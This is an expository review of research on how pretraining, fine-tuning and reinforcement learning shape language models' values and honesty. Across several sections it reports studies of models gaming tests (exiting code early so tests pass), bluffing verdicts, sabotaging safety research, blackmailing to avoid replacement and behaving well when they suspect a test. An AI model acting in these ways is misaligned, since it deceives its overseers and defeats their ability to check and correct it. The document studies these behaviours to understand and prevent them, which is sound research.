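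### Pretraining text about AI

Pretraining data contains a great deal of text about AI, including novels about murderous computers and technical papers about deceptive ones. A model trained on this text and then told it is an AI assistant might behave like the AIs described there, a possibility known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI.

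The team trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the remaining two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The team then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible actions, one acceptable and one misaligned but tempting. In one question, an AI designing its successor can secretly make the successor loyal to its own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, but the team wrote none for the 1,503 questions drawn from a textbook.

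| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same preference optimization on 270,000 pairs. Both stages included safety examples, but a difference from pretraining remained afterward. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary pretraining.

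Other results from the same experiment fit this view less well. After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the model with ordinary pretraining, although it had behaved worse beforehand. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to descriptions of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to correct. They also tried adding the aligned documents only in the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on ten times as many such documents throughout. If a small amount of text added late works almost as well as a large amount spread across pretraining, a similarly small amount of further training might undo the effect.

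The questions are also an easy test for the view. The model picks between two written options, and most of the documents describe near-copies of the situations in the article questions. The textbook results show that the effect of the aligned documents extends beyond those situations, but they don't show that it would extend to a model working on its own for hours. Tice and colleagues trained each variant only once and did not test RLVR.

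Midtraining can also change what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

### What supervised fine-tuning sets

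The best-known evidence that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sets a model's values comes from tracking opinions during training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using SFT and then preference optimization. They tested checkpoints on 550 questions about 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Drift magnitude is how much the average probability of one of these stances changes over a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps it takes for that average to come close to its highest or lowest value.

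SFT shifted opinions early and sometimes by a large amount. When Bhatia and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak in the first 9% of the run. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and barely changed the probability of a neutral one. These shifts match the stances the team found in the datasets. They classed 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones as supportive, although both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions.

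Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference-optimization methods to the fine-tuned models. PPO is reinforcement learning against a reward model, while DPO and SimPO train directly on pairs of answers. With two popular preference datasets, they report "minimal to no value drift". But on climate change, PPO raised support by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27. Both shifts were larger than the one Alpaca had caused in the small Llama model on immigration. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but it suggests that preference optimization can shift values even with ordinary data.

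Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small changes to a low "value gap" in common preference datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in length, tone and style, and rarely in the opinion they express. Training on such pairs therefore does little to change a model's opinions. To check this, the team built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When they marked the supporting answers as preferred, DPO produced a drift of 0.53 toward support on immigration, and SimPO produced 0.15. DPO moved the model only partway when they reversed the labels, because opposing answers had been rare after SFT.

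PPO still produced no drift toward support. The likely reason is its penalty for diverging from the SFT model, since a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. The result is therefore weaker evidence about reasoning models, whose developers sometimes drop that penalty, as the Olmo team did.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) reports a similar comparison on commercial models. Researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT, then compared them with the released models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two kinds of model scored much alike on moral dilemmas, on refusing harmless requests and on answering harmful ones. They also cheated at similar rates on a programming task that asked them to speed up an algorithm. If reinforcement learning were the main source of cheating, the models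 without it should have cheated less. The researchers had not expected this result, and they warn that it may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

The comparison shows at which stage a new Gemini model picks up these traits, but not where they come from. As with distilled models, SFT on other models' answers could pass on the effects of those models' reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes "hereditary" traits of this kind in the SFT-only Gemini, including negative emotion and blackmail in a contrived test. Removing the training examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly, so SFT may pass on values through examples that seem unrelated to them.

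### Reward models with inherited values

Even when training uses a reward, the values behind the reward may come from pretraining, because developers usually build reward models from language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored single-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

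To find where this began, the team compared the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to each word. A simple ratio would exaggerate differences between words that neither model would ever say, so they weighted it:

score = ½(*p* + *q*) × (ln *q* − ln *p*)

Here *p* is the word's probability under Gemma and *q* is its probability under Llama. A word with probabilities of 10% and 60% scores 0.35 × 1.79, or about 0.63. A word with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a million has a much larger ratio but scores almost zero. In one comparison of the chat versions, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models the team tried. The pretrained versions showed the same split between achievement and relationships, so the split did not begin in post-training.

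Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. With 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preferences, and even then a gap remained between Qwen and the other two families. Another team's reward models still differed after more than 630,000 preferences, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

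Pretraining can influence reinforcement learning this way only where a model does the grading. A program that checks mathematics answers is not pretrained, so it has no inherited bias toward "love" or "freedom". In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the effect could matter for the one-fifth of prompts that another language model scores. One-word answers are also a limited measure of values, and Christian and colleagues did not train chat models on their reward models to test how much of the difference carries over.

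### Training on known mixtures of opinion

Real training data mix opinions in unknown proportions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues reported an experiment, led from Kyoto University, in which they set the proportions themselves. They used three pairs of American groups: Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they chose survey questions on which the two groups' majority answers differ, then built 11 training sets in which the first group supplied 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the answers.

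Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were trained along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT then both in either order. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used an even mixture, so most models entered the last stage with no strong leaning.

The agreement score is the number of questions on which a model gives the first group's answer, divided by the number on which it gives either group's answer. If a model gives the Democratic answer to 84 questions, the Republican answer to 14, and some other answer to 2, its score is 84/98, or 0.86. The amplification score measures how much more lopsided the model is than its training data. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic, this model's amplification is 0.86 − 0.70 = +0.16. When the first group supplies less than half the training answers, the agreement score is subtracted from that group's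 share instead, so a positive number always means the model exaggerates the imbalance.

In a second experiment on party opinions, Liu and colleagues tested whether more training could bring a model that favored one party back to an even balance. They started with 11 versions of each model, ranging from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic, and tried every mixture in the last stage of training.

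| Training path | Average amplification | Versions out of 11 that no mixture could rebalance |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 points | none |
| SFT, then DPO | +17 points | at most 2 per model |
| SFT, then GRPO | +9 points | at most 2 per model |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4 points | 4 (Llama), 5 (Qwen), 8 (OLMo) |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +13 points | 3 (Llama), 7 (Qwen), 0 (OLMo) |

The amplification figures are averages across the three models and three pairs of groups, for questions that the training data covered in different words. In the second experiment, the SFT path is a second round of SFT.

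Training paths ending in GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least, but they could also fail to remove an existing preference. Both results may come from how GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose a model gives the Democratic answer to some question only 1% of the time. The chance of seeing that answer at least once in eight samples is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. In the other 92% of cases, all eight samples give the Republican answer, so the group contains no Democratic answer to strengthen. DPO makes models very confident in their answers, so a later GRPO stage has even less variety to compare.

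Three details of the design weaken the comparison between methods. SFT used a learning rate 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, so it may have changed opinions more easily partly because it took larger steps. On the three-stage paths, the model trained on the old opinions for two stages before the team tried to reverse them. The main score counts only a model's most probable answer, so a model that gave every Democratic answer a probability of 70% would match a 70% mixture exactly and still get an agreement score of 1. When the team used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear.

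The GRPO stage in this experiment also differed from reasoning training in that it rewarded opinions. For each question, it drew one group's answer and rewarded samples that matched it. The experiment therefore can't show how rewarding correct mathematics affects opinions. It does show that a strong preference can sometimes resist a reward aimed directly at it, which makes it more plausible that such a preference would survive a reward for something else.

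Another experiment by Liu and colleagues may help explain why filtering SFT data works badly. They had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary task datasets, including one of grade-school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. None of the questions called for an opinion. In every combination they tried, the smaller models' opinions still differed in the same direction as their teachers'.

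### When early values fade

Other experiments have found that later training can weaken values learned earlier. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) midtrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. The model then scored 60.2% on the English questions of a test of moral reasoning about animals. After SFT on coding examples, it scored 65.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. After SFT on general helpfulness examples, it scored 35.7%. Whether the value survived SFT therefore depended on the training data.

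GRPO lowered the scores further, even though it used only 1,500 prompts. On the full multilingual test, the midtrained model averaged roughly 44%, while the version then trained on coding scored 30.3% and the version trained on helpfulness scored 15.4%. This looks like the erosion that Byrnes expects. But a reward model graded the code rather than automatic tests, so the training was not RLVR. Also, 3,000 texts may instill a value much more weakly than ordinary pretraining does.

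The most direct test of whether midtrained values survive RLVR is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). Tomek Korbak and eight colleagues started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI that Tice and colleagues had released (about 340 million tokens) and a second on the same number of documents about misaligned AI. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through the same reasoning SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and question answering. The team left out safety training, which could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents. The finished models did about equally well on tests of science and programming.

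On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three copies ranked as expected, with the copy trained on text about aligned AI in first place and the copy trained on text about misaligned AI in last. All three scored much higher than the models in the original study, and the gaps between them were smaller.

The effect was weaker on tests that looked less like the documents. The team ran seven chat tests on matters such as following OpenAI's published rules for its models and deceiving users in conversations taken from real ChatGPT traffic. On five of them, the aligned and misaligned copies scored about the same. The aligned copy did better on a test of whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the misaligned copy did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On all seven, both scored at least as well as the copy with no extra documents,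 which may mean that reading about alignment helps however the stories end.

The team also tested the copies as agents, on tasks that tempt a model to break rules secretly and on coding problems that it can pass only by cheating. On average, the three copies did not differ significantly.

Reinforcement learning changed the chat scores more. As RLVR went on, scores rose on every chat test except blackmail. But on the multiple-choice questions, scores for the aligned copy and the copy with no extra documents stayed level or fell slightly.

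These results count against the view that values are fixed early. If pretraining and midtraining fixed a model's values, the copies should have stayed different in ordinary conversations, and the scores should not have kept moving during RLVR. SFT could have removed the differences between the copies, since all three had the same SFT, but it cannot explain why scores kept rising after SFT ended.

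The results count equally against the erosion view, which predicts that RLVR would make the models worse, since it rewarded only correct answers and no safety training compensated. On most of the chat tests, the models got better. Byrnes could reply that he expects drift mainly where bad behaviour helps a model reach its goal, and that few of the chat tests create that situation. The blackmail test does, and it was the exception to the improvement. But it is a single contrived scenario, and the o3 run described later in the report is a better test of his prediction.

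OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and lists several reasons for caution. The team tried only one kind of document, fictional scenarios about good or bad AIs. Documents that explain a model's rules, or show it reasoning about them, might work better. The 340 million tokens may have been too few, although 500 million were enough to change the much smaller models that Tice and colleagues trained. Adding the documents earlier, during pretraining, might have had a more lasting effect. The models may also have learned to recognise tests. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test would look more aligned than it is, which could affect both the comparison between copies and the rise during RLVR.

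Work with other documents has had mixed results. Anthropic trains its Claude models on documents that reflect the constitution it wrote for them, on SFT examples that follow the constitution, and in varied reinforcement-learning environments. It reports that each step lowers the rate of misbehaviour in tempting scenarios unlike those in training, so reinforcement learning improved values there too. In *Constitutional midtraining content presence drives alignment*, midtraining 120-billion-parameter models on constitutional material improved their default behaviour, but the advantage did not last in situations involving pressure or conflict.

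Geodesic Research, where Tice and several *Alignment Pretraining* co-authors work, has also become more cautious. It now says that adding documents about aligned AI is not "a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through commercial post-training. It thinks reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most important source of misalignment, and is looking for starting points that can withstand it.

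The organisation's toy model shows why that may be hard when bad behaviour earns more. Suppose an honest approach earns 0.8 on average, because the AI can't solve every problem, while cheating always earns 1. If the AI starts out honest 20% of the time, cheating 1% of the time and failing otherwise, the average reward is 0.17. The honest score then rises by 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.126 and the cheating score by only 0.01 × 0.83 = 0.008, so honesty becomes more common relative to cheating. But once the AI is honest 99% of the time and cheats the other 1%, the average reward is 0.802. Honest answers now earn slightly less than average, so training makes them less likely and cheating more likely. A good starting point delays the switch to cheating, but in this model enough training always causes it.

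## The view that the reward decides which way values move

Some researchers see reinforcement learning as a kind of selection with no moral direction of its own. Training strengthens whatever traits the higher-scoring answers to a prompt share, so a model can become more honest or learn to bluff, depending on which answers score higher. Byrnes, by contrast, expects reinforcement learning to make models ruthless by default.

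The traits can be habits of thought as well as visible behaviour. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing models in terms of "cognitive patterns", computations inside a model that influence its actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. The best controlled evidence, however, concerns a behaviour that researchers can count.

### When a bluff pays better than an honest attempt

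Suppose a model has to judge whether short programs are correct. When it answers "buggy", it must also give a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and a checker can run the program on that input. Tests can't confirm the answer "correct", because passing them doesn't rule out a bug. If training rewards "correct" whenever the tests find nothing, it also rewards that answer on every buggy program that the tests miss. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, call this answer a bluff and work out when training favours it.

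Let *b* be the payment for a bluff, *r* the payment for a working counterexample, and *p* the share of the model's counterexamples that work. A bluff always earns *b*. An honest attempt earns *r* with probability *p*, which is *pr* on average. If a GRPO group has *n* answers to one buggy program and *k* of them are bluffs, the expected mean reward is (*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*)/*n*. Subtracting that mean gives the expected advantages:

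- each bluff: (*n* − *k*)/*n* × (*b* − *pr*)
- each honest attempt: *k*/*n* × (*pr* − *b*)

If the group contains both kinds of answer, the two fractions are positive, so the direction of training depends only on the sign of *pr* − *b*. Training favours honest attempts when *pr*/*b* > 1 and bluffs when *pr*/*b* < 1.

One of the models they trained, a Qwen coding model with 3 billion parameters, started with *p* = 0.735. With *b* = 1 and a group of five bluffs and three attempts, the advantages are:

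| Payment for a working counterexample (*r*) | *pr*/*b* | Each bluff | Each honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.88 | +0.044 | −0.074 |
| 1.5 | 1.10 | −0.038 | +0.064 |

Raising the reward from 1.2 to 1.5 reverses the direction of training on these programs, with the reversal at 1/0.735, or about 1.36. This threshold is calculated without dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing them would move the threshold.

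### Why honesty can fall before it rises

The training set also contains correct programs, on which "correct" is the right answer. Updates on those programs make the model readier to say "correct" in general, including about buggy programs. To allow for this, Bottman and Oblomkov add a term, κ (kappa), to the condition. Honesty on buggy programs then rises at a given step if

*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + κ, where κ = *s* × (*W*ₒ × *c*)/(*W*ₜ × *b*)

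- *p̃* is the success rate *p*, with more weight on programs where the model is undecided between the two verdicts.
- *W*ₜ and *W*ₒ measure the model's total indecision on buggy programs and on correct ones. If the model calls a program buggy with probability *h*, that program adds *h*(1 − *h*), which is highest at *h* = 50% and close to zero when the verdict is nearly always the same.
- *c* is how much more the right verdict pays than the wrong one on a correct program. In the coding task it equals *b*, because a false alarm earns nothing.
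- *s* is how strongly an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program.

Imagine 100 buggy and 100 correct programs, with *s* = 1, *p̃* = 0.735, *b* = 1 and *r* = 1.5. At first the model calls half of the buggy programs and 20% of the correct ones buggy. Then *W*ₜ is 100 × 0.25 = 25, *W*ₒ is 100 × 0.16 = 16, and κ is 0.64. Since 1.10 is below 1.64, honesty falls. Later the model calls only 2% of the correct programs buggy, so *W*ₒ drops to about 2. If it still calls half of the buggy programs buggy, κ drops to 0.08. Since 1.10 is above 1.08, honesty rises.

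For the real coding models, 1 + κ started at about 2.1 when expressed in terms of the plain success rate. A reward of 1.5 therefore favours honesty only in the long run. The model should bluff more at first, and it will recover only if it keeps making some honest attempts. For honesty to rise from the first step, *r* would have to be about 2.1/0.735, or 2.9.

A reward much larger than that causes false alarms, because the push toward "buggy" carries over to correct programs and outweighs what the model learns from them directly. Bottman and Oblomkov put the threshold at a *pr*/*b* of about 2.15 to 2.2, which corresponds to an *r* of just under 3. So almost no reward makes this model more honest from the start without also causing false alarms.

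### What the training runs showed

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on code, on grade-school mathematics where "I don't know" earned a guaranteed reward, and on logic puzzles. In the puzzles, the model had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. The researchers could have rewarded only proven answers, but they also rewarded an unproved "derivable" to imitate the uncheckable verdict in the coding task. They measured honesty as the share of cases open to bluffing in which the model gave the honest verdict, and counted a run as collapsed if this share ended at 20% or less.

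Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended in collapse. Some runs slightly below 1 also ended honest, apparently because the models got better at finding valid answers, which raised *p*. To test that explanation, the team compared the checker with a lottery that gave honest attempts a reward of *r* at random, whether or not they were valid, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker gave more as the model improved.

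On the easier logic puzzles, at a ratio of 0.95, all four checker runs fell to 6–48% honest and then recovered to 68–85%. The success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, enough to lift the ratio above 1. All four lottery runs collapsed. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five checker runs and no lottery runs ended at least 60% honest, a difference that would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. The "race" in the paper's title is between honest attempts improving and bluffs displacing them.

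The early dip appeared too. When the team trained the Qwen coding model at a ratio of 1.25, it identified only 26% of buggy programs after ten steps. In a run without any correct programs, which removes κ, it identified 92%. But without correct programs to restrain it, the model was calling every correct program buggy by step 30. The ceiling also appeared roughly where the theory predicted. At a ratio of 2, the two coding models ended up recognising 79% and 78% of correct programs, about as many as before training, but at a ratio of 3 they recognised only 45% and 52%.

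These results suggest starting training with a large reward for checked honesty and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder logic puzzles, three runs trained this way stayed at least 67% honest after the reduction. Three runs trained with the smaller reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% at their lowest, and none ended above 47%.

Bottman and Oblomkov also looked inside models that had learned to bluff. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish derivable from underivable conclusions. They then applied the same probe to ten collapsed models. For a randomly chosen pair with one puzzle of each kind, the probe's scores put the two in the right order 92% to 99% of the time, so the models still had the information needed for an honest answer. But training had shifted the scores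 of underivable puzzles so far that the probe, with its original cutoff, misclassified 55% to 98% of them. The result fits a model that represents the truth and reports something else, though it can't show that the model intends to deceive.

In these controlled comparisons, the same starting model, trained on the same task by the same algorithm, learned to be honest or to bluff depending on the reward. But the experiments are small. Training lasted at most 200 steps, and many of the measured thresholds come from one or two runs. The honesty scores were also measured on new examples of the trained task, so a model that learned to bluff about programs might still be truthful about everything else.

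### How traits spread without being rewarded

In these experiments, the reward paid for bluffs directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, consider traits that the reward ignores, like the flattery in the earlier GRPO example. A trait "hitchhikes" when it becomes more or less common because training shifts probability between answers that have it and answers that don't. They describe this with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to explain how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population:

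Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω* × Δ*s*]

- *s* is the trait score of one answer to one prompt. For flattery, it could be 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. (It has nothing to do with the *s* in the formula for κ.)
- *T* is the trait level, the average of *s* over all the answers the model might give, and Δ*T* is its change over one training step.
- *ω* is the probability of an answer after the step divided by its probability before.
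- Cov(*ω*, *s*) is the covariance, which is the average of *ω* × *s* minus the average of *ω* times the average of *s*. It is positive if answers with the trait gain probability overall. This is the selection term.
- E[*ω* × Δ*s*] is the average change in the answers' own trait scores, weighted by *ω*. This is the transmission term.

The transmission term is zero for any trait that can be read from the text, such as flattery, because the training step doesn't change the text of a given answer. The term can matter for traits measured in a model's internal activity, since the same text may produce different activity after the step.

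Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and one training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8:

| Answer | Probability before | *ω* | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Correct and plain | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Wrong and flattering | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Wrong and plain | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

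The average of *ω* is always 1. The average of *ω* × *s* is 0.36 + 0.08 = 0.44 and the average of *s* is 0.40, so the covariance of *ω* and *s* is 0.44 − 0.40 = 0.04. Flattery rises from 40% to 44% of answers, although the reward depended only on correctness. If 10% of all answers had been flattering and correct, and 30% flattering and wrong, the same step would have lowered flattery from 40% to 36%.

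The equation is true by definition, so it can't by itself prove that rewards cause drift. The ratio *ω* measures how much each answer's probability changed, whatever the cause. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the equation as a way to account for changes between checkpoints, not to forecast them. The evidence that traits follow reward comes from their experiments.

The first was a simulation without a language model, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning a reward, and some answers also had a trait that did not affect the reward. Training made the trait more common overall when it was more common among good answers, and less common when it was more common among bad ones.

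In the second experiment, the team trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Except in a control run, each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested one of the four options. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. After training, the team measured how much a wrong hint swayed the model's answer. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time came to follow nearly every wrong hint. In the other runs, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end. The change calculated from the Price equation matched the measured change to within 0.033 on average in every condition.

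The result depends entirely on how trustworthy the hints were during training, which supports the view that reward decides which way values move. It is less clearly a case of hitchhiking, in which a trait such as flattery happens to appear in correct answers without helping to make them correct. Following hints was a useful strategy for a weak model, because a hint that is right half the time beats a random guess among four options.

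The third experiment comes closer to pure hitchhiking. Soubki and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics for 20 steps and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. Features that correlated with correct answers before training generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers became less active. Five control features with almost no correlation stayed near their starting levels overall. Most of the change happened in the first three to five steps, while accuracy kept improving. To keep the transmission term at zero, the team trained only the layers above the one it measured, which a developer could rarely do. The features had no known meaning, so the experiment doesn't show that a value such as honesty would behave the same way.

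Still, hitchhiking could explain why scores on most of the chat tests rose during RLVR in OpenAI's midtraining experiment, even though the training did not reward good conduct. Carefulness, for example, might help a model both solve problems and treat users well. Nobody has measured whether this happened.

The direction of drift can be close to arbitrary when nothing outside the model sets the reward. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a 2-billion-parameter Qwen chat model score its own answers from 0 to 9, mostly on questions about itself and on moral dilemmas. The 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, and each asked for the score in one of two ways, but they produced very different models. The original model always said it was Qwen, made by Alibaba, while trained versions called themselves anything from Llama-3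 to the Guardian Angel of China. Many claimed to have feelings, though some of these models answered yes to almost any question. Zhong calls it mostly a toy project, but it shows that 600 steps of reinforcement learning can overwrite traits that a small model had at the end of its earlier training, and that chance can decide which traits replace them.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

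Some traits may spread because they earn reward on many tasks. The one that worries researchers most is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what its grader will reward and acts accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, or earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A simple game-playing program that exploits a scoring bug is reward hacking, even though it has no concept of reward. If a language model considers faking its test results but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, it is seeking reward without hacking it.

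The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to ask when reward-seeking should win. Suppose a model reasons about its reward with probability *q* and otherwise relies on local skills, which are habits that work on one kind of task. If *S* is the average reward when it reasons about reward and *L* is the average when it doesn't, then:

average reward = *qS* + (1 − *q*)*L*

With *q* = 1%, *S* = 0.6 and *L* = 0.4, reward-seeking earns more reward, so training raises *q*. But 99% of the attempts use local skills, and in the toy model each approach improves in proportion to its use. *L* may therefore catch up with *S* before reward-seeking becomes common. On a single kind of task, reward-seeking becomes common only if it has a lasting advantage or improves unusually fast.

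More varied training changes this if reward-seeking carries over between tasks better than local skills do. Suppose a model trains on 20 tasks, and progress in reward-seeking on one task brings half as much progress on each of the others. Reward-seeking on each task then improves at 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times the rate it would from that task alone. Local skills that don't carry over gain nothing from the other 19 tasks. In simulations, enough variety could overcome even a very low starting probability of reward-seeking. Each tenfold drop in that probability multiplied the number of tasks needed by about the same factor.

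Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more formal account. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on language models in several reinforcement-learning set-ups. The framework predicts that for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

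Other strategies also carry over well between tasks. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably does. Varied training might favour careful reasoning, or a real wish to help, just as strongly as reward-seeking. Another reader suggested that reward-seeking might depend on local skills, since knowing what a grader rewards is of little use to a model that can't do the task. In that case the extra reasoning would be mostly wasted. The toy model leaves out this dependence, and the argument built on it requires reward-seeking to have an advantage on average, which could differ from one training set to another.

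Measurements so far are mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of o3 from one reinforcement-learning run sided more with the grader, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect in Olmo 3. Reward-seeking is not always harmful. A model that always tries to do what a good grader would want could behave well, at least while it predicts that something like a good grader is watching.

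### When learned cheating spreads to other behaviour

Reinforcing one narrow behaviour can also change how a model acts in largely unrelated situations. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not disclose. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AIs should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. When the team changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer-security class, this wider misbehaviour did not appear.

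That experiment used SFT on examples picked to be harmful. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, tested whether reinforcement learning could have the same effect. The team, mostly at Anthropic, took a pretrained model and taught it ways to cheat on coding tasks, through either synthetic documents or the prompt. One trick was to make a program exit early with a code that signals success, so the tests appear to pass. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding environments they knew to be vulnerable to these tricks, taken from Anthropic's production training.

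The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time its scores worsened on tests of other kinds of misconduct. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals while pretending to be well behaved. When tested as a coding agent on a safety-research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Conventional safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A developer who tested such a model only in conversation could easily conclude that the problem was gone.

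The most surprising remedy was inoculation prompting, or describing the unwanted behaviour as acceptable in the prompts used during training. With one such line, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. A likely explanation is that in human writing, people who cheat when told not to tend to be untrustworthy in other ways. Reinforcing forbidden cheating may therefore strengthen a generally untrustworthy character, whereas the model may learn permitted cheating as something more like playing a game by unusual rules.

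This result complicates the view that the reward determines everything. The checker rewarded the same tricks with and without the extra line, yet the models drifted by very different amounts. The drift seems to have also depended on what a rewarded action implied about the model's character, and a model learns such associations mainly from human text. Pretraining may therefore have determined what else spread when the reward made cheating more common.

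The experiment also doesn't show how often ordinary training produces the same effect, because the team told the model about the tricks in advance and chose environments where they worked. Inoculation prompting limits the side effects of cheating without stopping the cheating. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), whose work Bottman and Oblomkov discuss, provide some evidence that learned cheating can differ from general deception inside a model. After RLVR, a probe fitted to the kind of task the model was trained on could still separate hacked code from honest code, while probes for general deception did much worse.

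### Whether imperfect rewards rescue the erosion view

A defender of Byrnes could accept all of this and still argue that reinforcement learning will erode human values in practice even if it has no built-in direction, because real rewards always have loopholes and a model given enough training will find them.

A small flaw in the reward may not reverse the direction of learning. Using a model of GRPO that Bottman and Oblomkov relate to their own, Rad and colleagues (2026) calculate that a noisy checker makes a model worse only if it passes wrong answers more often than right ones. A checker that passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones should still push a model toward right answers.

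But those percentages are averages, and a model can learn to produce a kind of wrong answer that the checker always passes. That answer gets the same reward as a successful honest solution, so in the notation of *Honesty Is a Race*, *r* equals *b* and *pr*/*b* stays below 1 unless honest attempts always succeed. Rewarding honesty more, as Bottman and Oblomkov did, is possible only when the checker can distinguish an honest attempt from a bluff, which it can't do for wrong answers it always passes.

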